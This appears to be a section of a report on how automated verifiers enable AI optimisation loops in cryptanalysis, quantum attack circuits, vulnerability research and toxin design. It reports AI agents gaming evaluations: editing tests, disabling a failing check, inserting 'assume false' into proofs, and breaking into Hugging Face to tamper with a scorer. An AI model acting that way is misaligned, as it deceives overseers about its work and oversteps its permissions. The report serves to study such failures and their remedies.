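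Many of the same people returned to the problem in September with *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026). They report that repaired circuits still need fewer resources than Google's published low-gate limits. They do not formally claim to have beaten Google, because the two groups count resources differently and have different evidence of correctness. The evidence for the low-qubit circuits is weaker, because participants tuned some of their shortcuts to the test inputs. The contest paper warns against taking the results as evidence that these circuits work on all inputs.

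Optimising against an incomplete check can make the result worse than it was at the start. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the true quality of each explanation, which depended on citing the features of the request that determined the decision and leaving out the rest. They then trained the model against a simpler verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes that check, and the model learned to include unnecessary ones. In one explanation, it cited eight features when three would have been enough.

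The simpler verifier's score reached 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true measure raised quality to 0.871. The drop in true quality appeared in all ten replication runs, though its size varied. Most of the loops in earlier sections leave the language model unchanged, so they would not train it to pad. But they also select candidates by score, so padding would spread through a population of programs just as well.

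### Agents that tamper with their grading

A proposer that only returns edited code can exploit a flaw in the verifier but can't modify the verifier itself. An agent with a command line may be able to edit the tests, read the answers or change the program that records the score.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations in late 2025 and found agents gaming their scores in various ways. Some edited the tests meant to judge their code. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, disabled the check instead. Those models are now old, but the most serious known case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study of those agents by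 investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparisons in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

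| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. The argument is even stronger for optimisation loops, because a loop keeps whatever scores best, and a successful cheat often scores better than honest work. If each of the 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day run had offered an opening to cheat, a rate of 0.8% would have produced about six false results, and a rate of 62.8% about 440. Most experiments probably offer no such opening, so the real numbers should be lower, but even one false result matters if the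 loop builds on it.

Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start to cheat on harder versions, according to evidence Rogero cites. Optimisation loops often run for long periods without progress, and when a record is already optimal, only cheating can improve the score. For example, an agent might keep failing to find a 179-comparator sorting network for 31 inputs because none exists.

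Asking agents not to cheat does not reliably stop them. In one METR test from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Gray Swan's lowest figures suggest that some developers have since made considerable progress, but a person running a loop may well choose a model for its price or lack of restrictions.

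### Remedies and their limits

The direct remedy for test-set selection is to draw the tests after the circuit is final. A contest with a central server can do this by adding its own random number to the hash, but Google's proof had to work without such a server. On 9,024 fresh inputs, the July record would get about 17 sums wrong on average. Since some errors are acceptable, the contest could also measure the error rate and include it in the score. Measuring a rate of 0.19% precisely enough to judge an improvement of 0.05% would take about six million inputs, or fewer if both circuits ran on the same ones. This is practical for a new record but not for every proposal.

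New tests don't help when the bug is in the program that runs them. Trail of Bits' circuit computed the sums correctly and would have passed tests on any number of new inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared ways of detecting the cheating. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

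Isolating the scoring system from the model deals with tampering. In CAISI's logs, the SWE-bench agents that edited their tests gained nothing, because the scoring system restored the original files before grading. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* similarly advises AlphaEvolve customers to keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't read, to check that the model has changed only the code it was allowed to change, and to test the winning programs on new data. It also recommends being suspicious of very fast programs, since one that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer in advance.

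However, isolation protects the verifier from changes but doesn't fix flaws already in it. Trail of Bits left Google's program unaltered and gave it an input that its developers had not expected. Hiding the scoring code can make such flaws harder to find, but the code can't be hidden if the public has to be convinced by the verifier's results. Hiding it would also stop outsiders from finding and reporting bugs as Trail of Bits did. An agent trying to cheat may also look for a way around the isolation, as the Hugging Face case shows.

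Formal proof can replace sampling. A proof that a circuit adds points correctly covers every input, so there is no test set to choose. An approximate circuit needs a proof that only a limited share of inputs fail. In both cases the specification has to be frozen, as it was for Google's teams of agents. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, but a person reviews each specification before the system freezes it. The software then stops the agents from editing the specification, and a separate agent repeats every check from a clean start.

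These precautions respond to real behaviour, such as that of a model Philipp cites, which learned to insert the instruction "assume false" into its proofs. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the verifier accepted whatever came next. Philipp's project also found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that many verifiers rely on to decide whether a logical statement holds. When Philipp tested the system's defences with attacks, the formally verified checkers stopped all of them, but the ordinary software that enforced the rules let attacks through in six places, which Philipp then fixed.

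Freezing a specification prevents changes to it but doesn't make it correct. Google's simulator lacked a check on repeated qubits. If a frozen specification had included that simulator, an agent could have given a flawless proof about a circuit that no quantum computer can run. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

People can look for such mistakes before they start a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past cases of reward hacking into eight recurring kinds of flaw, turned them into a checklist, and built a system in which coding agents attack a benchmark to find its weaknesses. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations whose true quality they knew. The verifier that rewarded padding did so 21% of the time. They predicted which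 kind of failure training would produce from this error rate, whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, and a short trial run. The method needs examples of known quality, which are easy to make for point addition because anyone can break a correct circuit on purpose.

### What a wrong score does to estimates of risk

A flawed verifier can waste the time of someone trying to misuse the method. Someone who ran an optimisation loop against Google's original simulator might have ended up with a circuit full of impossible resets, and without training in quantum computing, they might not have noticed. Drivers find out about a faulty warehouse algorithm on the first day, but an error in a quantum attack circuit could go unnoticed for years because nobody has a machine big enough to run it.

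This is weak protection, though. The bugs in Google's simulator are now public and fixed. An attacker would need only a few extra runs to overcome the errors that test-set selection lets through, and could tell at once whether a run worked by checking the recovered private key against the public one.

Defenders have no such check, because they have to decide when to replace elliptic-curve cryptography years before anyone can try an attack, using estimates of what it would take. A forged proof with believable numbers could persuade them that the danger was much closer than it is, and could frighten cryptocurrency holders into selling. Tests of AI hacking ability can similarly overstate what a model can do. On one task in CAISI's logs, GPT-4o had to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader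 counted this as a success.

The score can also miss a better algorithm, and this error is harder to notice. The contest's verifier accepts only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. If a better attack circuit needs other operations, it can't appear on the leaderboard, however hard people and agents search. The best score is therefore evidence that a certain amount of hardware is enough for an attack, but it can't show that an attack needs that much.

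## Which other sensitive research can be scored automatically?

Google's verifier checks a quantum attack circuit in seconds at almost no cost, and a lower score roughly means that an attacker would need a smaller quantum computer. An optimisation loop can work on other sensitive research only if it has a comparable check. The most important factors are how fast the check is, how much it costs, how closely its result tracks real harm, and whether it gives a graded score or only a pass or fail.

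On these measures, conventional cryptanalysis comes closest to the quantum circuits, as long as the attack is small enough to run. Software vulnerabilities also have a clear signal, but it takes more work to obtain and is a weaker indicator of harm. Researchers in chemistry and biology can get scores quickly, but they need slower tests for reliable results.

### Attacks that run

Conventional cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic systems using ordinary computers. If someone claims to have found a secret key, anyone can try it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, argue that exact definitions and instant checks make the field better suited to AI agents than sciences that depend on slow laboratory work. Their agents found two messages that have the same fingerprint under a weakened version of the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard.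 This solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years, and a computer can confirm the solution in milliseconds. It was one of thirteen results that together cost less than $1,000 in language-model use, not counting the computing power for running the attacks.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that were more ambitious and cost about $100,000 each in model use. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key. The company's researchers developed both attacks with the model Claude Mythos Preview and announced them on 28 July 2026.

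HAWK was a candidate for the post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, advanced it to a third round in May 2026, after it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover the private key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices.

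According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack much easier. The attacker would only have to find a short vector in a lattice of about half the original dimension, and the difficulty of that problem grows exponentially with the dimension. Nobody had found a symmetry that an attacker could use until Mythos Preview did. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that the attack then requires a manageable number of short-vector searches in dimension n/2 + 1, which is 129 for HAWK-256 and 257 for HAWK-512.

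For HAWK-256, the smallest version and only a practice target for cryptanalysts, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512 it fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and for HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182, both counted in logic gates. The designers proposed these two larger versions for use, and attacking them is still impractical. However, restoring the original security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. According to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), HAWK left the NIST process on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

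The work took about 60 hours. Several agents read the literature, did mathematics and ran experiments, while a researcher who was not a lattice specialist gave occasional, mostly organisational advice. One agent rejected the key idea too early, but another worked out how to use it. The automatic check came at the end, when the agents wrote a program that carries out the whole attack and recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. No program scored each idea along the way, so this was not strictly an optimisation loop.

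An earlier attack on HAWK shows how much can be learned by running a program. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) described a method that would need so little extra computation as keys grew that larger keys would hardly help. But the method relied on four untested assumptions from number theory. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recounts testing it over two days with a few hundred prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In these tests, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded at a very small size, and none of 51 succeeded at double that size.

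The 51 failures are weak evidence by themselves, since even an unchanged success rate would have produced only about 0.35 successes. The stronger evidence was that a quantity Saarinen expects to govern the number of attempts rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, while the paper's formula implied that the work should rise roughly eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions. Cong Ling, a co-author of the June paper, accepted that the assumption was wrong and told other cryptographers that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis.

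### Attacks that exist only on paper

The 128-bit version of AES scrambles a message in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The strongest earlier attack of this type on seven rounds dates from 2013 and takes about 2^99 steps. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini present Mythos Preview's improvement, which takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, making it 200 to 800 times faster.

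Both attacks assume the attacker can get messages of their choice encrypted under the unknown key. The attacker builds a huge table in advance of the ways the middle rounds can behave, then guesses just enough of the key to strip off the outer rounds and looks up the result in the table. If it is there, the guess is probably right.

The 2013 attack has to guess nine bytes of the key. Mythos Preview found a way to summarise the data so that the summary is the same for every value of one of those bytes. The attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first, computing the summary took so much work that it cancelled out this gain, so the model had to find several shortcuts.

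The range from 200 to 800 comes from different ways of counting steps. The usual convention counts table lookups and leaves out some other work. The choice of measure matters even more, because the attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, about 4 × 10^31, and collecting them would take more effort than the computation. One standard measure of an attack is the largest of its time, memory and data. As Nasr and Carlini acknowledge, the main version of the new attack does not improve on that measure. A rebalanced version lowers it from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. An optimisation loop could use either the step count or this measure as its reward function, and the two would lead it towards different attacks.

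Nobody can run an attack with 2^89 steps, so the check had to be indirect. Mythos Preview took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not specialists in cryptography, so experts might have been quicker. Their main checks were these:

- They proved that the summary stays the same when it should, and used the proof language Lean for the claim that wrong guesses rarely match.
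- On real AES data, they tried all 4.3 billion values of four key bytes. Only the correct value matched.
- They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight test keys.
- They timed the two steps that the full attack would repeat most often.

The miniature shows that the parts of the attack fit together, but not that the attack is faster than the alternatives, because trying every 24-bit key would be quicker. The timings measure only parts of the attack. People had to judge whether the separate checks together supported the full claim, because a program could not.

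*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same component of AES, a step that computes inverses. The university researchers submitted the paper the day after Anthropic's announcement. The overlap makes it more likely that the approach is sound and suggests that human specialists were already close to it.

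Anthropic's confidence in an attack depends heavily on whether researchers can run it. Mythos Preview later attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic has studied this attack for less time and does not yet fully understand it, but is much more confident that it works, because researchers can pick a random key and check that the attack recovers it.

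### Making a graded score out of pass and fail

Trying to recover a key gives only a pass-or-fail result, but researchers can get a graded signal by weakening the cipher and then gradually strengthening it. In Liu and colleagues' method, which builds on this, agents first work out an attack on a version small enough to break with the available computers, then run it. If the attack succeeds, the theory behind it is probably right, and the agents can extend it to more rounds.

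This also helps with a problem Anthropic had with AES. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher and gave up. The researcher had to send several messages insisting on a new and publishable attack. Liu and colleagues describe the same tendency in other models, which treat a published claim that one approach fails as proof that every approach fails. An attack that works on a smaller version is good evidence that some approach could still work.

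The difficulty of breaking a cipher can rise very unevenly as rounds are added, though. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) gives the complexity of the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES as roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100. A computer can carry out the first almost instantly, the second with some effort and the third not at all. A loop that has broken six rounds therefore has no nearby target for measuring its progress towards seven. A technique that works on a weakened cipher may also fail on the full one.

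The difficulty ratings of public challenges may not match how hard they are to solve. Saarinen used AI experiments to find an improved attack on McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, and solved five challenges set by the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. A laptop solved the challenge rated 252 in about six minutes, while a server needed four and a half hours for the one rated 129. The ratings measure the work of a crude brute-force attack, so they are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a better attack. The pass-or-fail check was still reliable, because the official scripts confirmed every recovered key. The attack works only for particular settings and does not break the standardised version of McEliece.

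### What an automatic check accepts as a break

CryptanalysisBench is the broadest test so far of how well this kind of scoring works. Fluri and colleagues assembled 191 tasks, mostly from schemes submitted to NIST competitions. The agent can read a scheme's source code, but a separate program holds the secret keys and answers only the requests that the rules allow. The agent has to write a script that wins a precisely defined game, such as recovering the key, forging a message or finding two inputs with the same hash.

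The verifier then reruns the script with new secrets, so a lucky set of inputs doesn't help the way it did in the ECDSA.Fail contest. In some games the script only has to choose between two possibilities, so random guessing would win about half the rounds. In those games the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time.

The benchmark has 49 schemes with known practical attacks and 142 for which there was generally no published attack that anyone could run. Agents attacked the second group both at full strength and in three weakened versions. These are the numbers of schemes that each model broke in July 2026, with two hours for each task:

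| Model | Known practical attack (of 49) | No known practical attack, any version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 | 24 |

The first column probably includes some attacks that the models remembered from their training data. Fluri and colleagues tested this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme that other researchers broke in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models broke AIMer when they could collect plenty of data, but none reproduced the published attack or succeeded with as little data as that attack needs.

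The second column needs even more care. Across all five models, agents broke 14 schemes in that group at full strength. When Fluri and colleagues read the attacks, they found that only two exploited a flaw in the design, while two exploited gaps in the written specification and ten exploited bugs in the sample code. One of the design flaws was in SpoC, an encryption scheme from a competition to design encryption for small devices. Two models independently found that two requests were enough to recover its full 128-bit key, which apparently nobody had noticed before. The other design flaw, in KINDI, also revealed an error in that scheme's published security proof.

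The verifier accepted all 14 because every script won its game, but the automatic score does not distinguish a bug in the code from a flaw in the design. People had to do that by reading the agents' work. A bug in widely used code is as useful to an attacker as a design flaw, but the difference is crucial to a standards agency because programmers can fix a bug without changing the standard.

Weakening the schemes introduced errors too. In one case, the weakened hash function ignored the last part of long messages, so finding two inputs with the same hash was trivial. Each model had eight or nine wins that relied on such errors. On full-strength schemes that they could not break, most models spent their remaining time looking for a way around the rules. They did not find one, because the secrets were in a separate container.

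Giving Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two raised its total from 42 to 47 in the first group and from 61 to 75 in the second. In most of the newly solved tasks, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run, and it used the extra time to find a practical method and write a working program. The final check takes little compute, but an agent can spend hours turning a correct idea into something the verifier can run.

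The benchmark also leaves out attacks like the one on seven-round AES, because nobody could run the attack script. Fluri and colleagues suggest writing the security games in a formal proof language, so that a computer could check a theoretical attack without running it.

None of these attacks threatened a system in use, although in December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

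### Software vulnerabilities

If an input crashes a program, the program has a fault, and anyone can confirm it by running the input again. A working exploit is stronger evidence because it shows that an attacker could use the fault. An automated loop can use either one to discard false alarms without asking a person.

Producing that evidence is the slow part. An agent reads the code, suspects a weakness, then has to find out whether any input can trigger it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 300 runs on open-source projects. Checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming it, and checks took up 73.8% of the time. On average, agents formed 32 suspicions per run and began checking 24, and they abandoned 63% of the checks they began. All the runs used one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and another language model sorted the agents' steps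 into forming and checking, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. A quantum circuit is different because the verifier can run the candidate directly.

A crash is also a pass-or-fail signal, so conventional bug-hunting programs use the amount of code an input reaches as a substitute score. This gives a search something to improve, but an input can reach more code without triggering a fault.

A high score is less closely linked to real harm than in cryptanalysis. Many crashes are useless to an attacker. An exploit that works in a test environment may fail on a system with different settings, additional defences or staff who notice the attempt. The test may also reward the wrong thing, as when GPT-4o overloaded a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A verifier that counts crashes scores a fault in an abandoned program the same as one in software that hospitals depend on.

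People therefore still have to sort the results. Anthropic observes that language models already find more bugs than people can sort, confirm and fix through the usual processes, and predicts the same for academic cryptography. With a reliable signal that a fault exists, the bottleneck has moved to deciding which faults matter.

### Chemistry and biology

Drug designers often pair a generative model, which proposes new molecules, with a predictor, which estimates properties such as toxicity from past measurements. The predictor's output works as a reward function, and predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed this objective in the 2022 drug-discovery work mentioned earlier, and their model produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

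The candidates included known chemical weapons as well as new molecules that the predictor rated as even more toxic. Urbina and colleagues published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from 2026, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Finding known weapons suggests that the predictor had learned something real about toxicity, but it is much weaker evidence about the new molecules, because nobody had measured their toxicity.

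This score is as good as the one for quantum circuits in speed, cost and grading. Each candidate took about half a second on average, and every molecule gets a number that a search can try to improve. But the number is only an estimate of what a molecule would do, whereas Google's simulator calculates what a circuit does.

Optimisation makes the errors in such guesses worse. Suppose that a predictor's score is the true value plus an error,

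score = truth + error,

and that the two vary independently around zero in bell-shaped distributions. For a candidate with a given score, the expected true value is

score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, half of a top candidate's apparent advantage is error on average. If the errors have four times the variance, four-fifths of it is. Testing more candidates raises the best score but does not change this proportion.

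Real predictors are likely to do worse than this simple model, because their errors tend to grow as a search moves away from the molecules they were trained on. A search for unusually high scores will also tend to find molecules that the predictor scores wrongly. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 article on generative drug design, says that predictors often generalise poorly because their data are sparse or biased, and names reward hacking as a problem the field has to solve.

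Models can now predict some specific toxic effects well. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review, reports models for one kind of heart risk that score above 0.90 on compounds held out for testing. Given one compound that has the effect and one that doesn't, such a model would rank them correctly more than nine times in ten. *From Algorithms to Assets*, another 2026 review, cites studies in which predictors matched or beat animal tests for specific kinds of toxicity. But predicting one effect accurately does not establish how harmful a new molecule would be overall. Test compounds may also be much more similar to familiar compounds than the molecules a search produces are.

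Published drug projects show that laboratory results can differ greatly from computer predictions. *Challenges and applications of artificial intelligence in infectious diseases and antimicrobial resistance* describes a project in which researchers made and tested 28 designed molecules, eight of which had the properties they wanted. That is a useful success rate, but the researchers needed laboratory tests to identify the eight. *Using Generative Modeling to Endow with Potency Initially Inert Compounds*, from 2024, reports that the only active compound the researchers could obtain raised serious toxicity concerns, even though they had screened out compounds that a model predicted would be toxic.

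These projects were looking for molecules that were both effective and safe, so their success rates don't carry over directly to misuse. But they do show that a good predicted score doesn't establish that a molecule will have the predicted effect. Experiments on cells and animals are slow and expensive, and they are an imperfect guide to effects on people because results can differ between species. A score for predicted toxicity also doesn't measure whether anyone could make the substance or cause harm with it in practice. A loop can produce thousands of candidates in an afternoon, but it can't learn from its mistakes until someone has done the experiments.

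Faster design may therefore only leave more designs waiting for laboratory tests. Automation can shorten some of the work, but *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* argues that success depends on scientific judgement that no automated pipeline can fully replace. Better predictors would narrow the gap between design and testing, but their training data comes from the same slow experiments.

On the four measures, the fields compare roughly as follows:

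| Field and type of check | Speed | Cost | Fidelity to real harm | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum attack circuits, simulation | Seconds | Very low | Moderate, since no machine can run the attack yet | Graded |
| Cryptanalysis, attack that runs | Milliseconds to hours | Low | High for the exact version tested | Pass or fail, graded by weakening the cipher |
| Cryptanalysis, attack on paper | Weeks | High, mostly expert time | Low, since nobody can carry it out | Graded, but depends on how one counts |
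| Software, crash or exploit | Fast to repeat, slow to produce | Low to repeat, higher to produce | Moderate, since the fault is real but may not matter | Mostly pass or fail |
| Chemistry and biology, predictor | Under a second | Very low | Low for unfamiliar molecules | Graded |
| Chemistry and biology, laboratory | Slow | High | Higher, but still imperfect for people | Graded |

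## How far do these loops lower the barrier to entry?

A better algorithm is only one part of an attack. Someone has to choose the problem, think of a way to solve it, write the code, check that it works, pay for the work and then use the result to cause harm. AI agents have made the code much easier to write, and a ready-made verifier makes it much easier to check. The evidence is mixed on how much agents help people think of solutions. Agents have helped least with choosing the problem and with using the result to cause harm, which for quantum attacks requires a quantum computer more powerful than any yet built.

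### Choosing the problem

Google and Eigen Labs had already chosen the problem for the participants in ECDSA.Fail. Someone starting alone would have had to know that point addition accounts for most of the attack's computation, that qubits and Toffoli gates are the resources to save, and that leftover values in scratch qubits ruin the calculation. Specialists had worked this out over many years, and the contest's score and tests reflect it.

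In Anthropic's work on AES, the researcher supplied no cryptographic ideas but kept the model on a worthwhile target. After the model had made some progress on six rounds, the researcher asked why it didn't try seven. The next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher told it not to. Someone who knew nothing about the field might have believed the model's early claim that there was nothing left to find in AES.

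*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises a similar doubt about machine learning. Agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but tests of such tasks cover only a narrow part of research. Somebody has to turn a vague goal into an easily verified task before an optimisation loop can start.

Cryptography has an unusual number of ready-made targets. NIST publishes the schemes it is considering, and CryptanalysisBench packages many such schemes with rules and automatic scoring. A newcomer can pick a target without knowing much because experts wrote these lists. The evidence doesn't show that agents have made choosing a target much easier.

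### Having the idea

The agents in ECDSA.Fail missed the most important idea, record and replay, until Schrottenloher had applied it to elliptic curves. Gidney points out that elliptic-curve circuits contain the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum circuits, so an improvement to one kind of circuit tends to help the others. A specialist who reads widely will notice these connections, but a newcomer may not know which papers to look at. The contest's agents didn't make up for that lack of knowledge in the short time they had.

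Anthropic's results are evidence the other way. Over three days, the AES researcher sent only three substantive messages, all telling the model to aim higher or stay on target. The model found the central trick itself after writing several hundred million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), and had written about a billion by the time it had refined the attack. The human advice in the HAWK work was also mostly organisational.

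Several differences could explain why the agents did better there. Anthropic used a model it had not released to the general public, spent heavily on each attack and let the agents work for days. The AES and HAWK attacks were also its two strongest results. Some of its other attempts achieved gains of less than tenfold, against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. Anthropic hasn't said how many runs found nothing.

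Specialists are starting to rely on models for ideas too. A researcher told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. The magazine describes two papers on unclonable encryption, a specialised area of quantum cryptography, that nearly collided, and warns that this can happen when separate groups ask the same model the same question. If so, the answer depends less on who asks. But these researchers already knew which questions were open and worth asking, so this is better evidence that models help experts than that models can replace them.

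### Writing the code

The barrier has fallen most clearly in writing the circuit code. A reversible circuit for point addition contains millions of operations, and one wrong gate can make the result wrong. In ECDSA.Fail, agents wrote and repaired most of this code. Participants could give an agent a long-running goal and let it repeatedly propose, build and test designs with little supervision.

They also wrote down what they had learned for agents to use. Long and colleagues describe reusable "skills", sets of instructions for recurring jobs such as reducing the number of qubits or diagnosing failed reversible circuits. People could add new techniques and new kinds of failure to the relevant skill as they discovered them. A newcomer's agent can then follow a procedure that the newcomer couldn't have written and may not fully understand.

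Agents can also help improve these instructions. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social media posts about autoresearch, describes a developer whose agents studied their own failed sessions and rewrote a skill, raising its pass rate on a set of tests from 42% to 88%. A person approved each change. This is one developer's report about one skill, so it doesn't show how large the gains usually are.

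### How expert were the participants?

Anyone with access to the public code could enter ECDSA.Fail, and more than 100 people contributed. Drake wrote in a post that several non-experts, including a teenager, kept finding valid improvements, and that the barrier to entry was refreshingly low.

The best-known story about amateurs comes from Eigen Labs itself. According to Coinlive, its founder, Sreeram Kannan, announced that two students on the team had reproduced about 80% of Google's secret improvement in a weekend. Gautham Anant, an undergraduate, improved the existing circuits about twofold, and Gajesh, an 18-year-old researcher, improved them further with a custom cluster of agents.

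The details are uncertain, because the accounts conflict and all come from people promoting the contest or repeating the promoters' posts. Clauday repeats a claim that a 23-year-old undergraduate with no quantum training halved the resources needed by the best published circuit, using a MacBook and a $200 subscription to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but its introduction says the subscriber was a teenager. Another post in the same digest says the two students got within a factor of two of Google's result, which isn't the same as getting 80% of the way there. The contest then opened with a circuit that scored 3.6 times as high as Google's, which fits neither description, though the organisers may have deliberately started from a weaker one.

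There is better evidence about the six participants whom Long and colleagues credit with key breakthroughs. Gajesh Naik, almost certainly the 18-year-old in Kannan's story, is at Eigen Labs. Bartosz Naskręcki works at two Polish universities, Joe Doyle at Trail of Bits, Theodore Pender at the Starknet Foundation, and the pseudonymous BitWonka at Octav. The paper gives no affiliation for Matt Zweil.

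Some of the contributors who worked for blockchain or security companies may have been new to quantum circuit design, but they were probably comfortable with code, and some had colleagues they could ask. Most of the other contributors appear only under their GitHub usernames, and Long and colleagues don't report their training. They also don't know how many people tried and gave up.

The HAWK result has a similar limitation. The person directing the agents wasn't an expert in lattices but had a background in theoretical computer science, worked at the company that built the model, and consulted academics about the results. So there is good evidence that people with technical skills can now contribute outside their specialism, but very little evidence about people without those skills.

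### Checking the result

With a verifier like the contest's, a newcomer and their agent can both find out in seconds whether a circuit passes. In a digest entry about coding agents, a developer reports catching 35 false claims of completed tasks during one sprint, a short period of planned work. A program that checks each claim keeps most such errors out of the next round.

Without an automatic verifier, checking a result can take more expertise than finding it. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the AES attack and write the paper. Clauday also describes AutoMedBench, a test from NVIDIA and the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which six leading models each tried 24 medical AI research tasks. The agents could often get a set of programs running, but they were consistently weakest at validating the results. Newer models may do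 better, although validation remains hard for people too.

A novice can also misunderstand what a successful check has established. In April 2026 Project Eleven, a company concerned with quantum threats to cryptocurrencies, awarded a one-bitcoin prize for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a public quantum computer. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Quantum Alarm Backfires* reports that another programmer, Yuval Adam, replaced the calls to the quantum computer with random numbers and got indistinguishable results.

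The key was correct, and Gidney thought the circuit looked valid. But a 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, so random guesses and an ordinary check can soon find it. The check showed that the program had found the key, but not that the quantum computer had helped. Someone who understood the problem had to suggest the right comparison.

### What it costs

Anthropic's two attacks cost about $100,000 each in model use. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could. The figure excludes the researchers' time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 300 hours of checking would cost another $30,000. Agents can cost much less on smaller problems. Liu and colleagues spent under $1,000 in total on thirteen results.

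Figures for ECDSA.Fail are scarce. The $200 subscription, if the story is right, is the price of one tool for one participant. Participants also had to search for a set of tests that their circuits would pass. Three consumer graphics cards, each rented for about $0.46 an hour, could finish a search in about three hours for roughly $4. Someone who wanted a good circuit and didn't care about the leaderboard could skip this search.

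The $200 price of joining the contest is 500 times less than $100,000, but it excludes what other people had already paid to improve the circuits each participant started from. If 100 people spent $200 each, finding the final circuit would have cost $20,000 in total, though nobody has published the real figure.

The contest does show that a large search can be divided into pieces that individuals can afford. A single team has to decide in advance whether a problem is worth $20,000, while participants in an open contest make 100 smaller decisions, and many may take part out of curiosity.

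### Turning a result into harm

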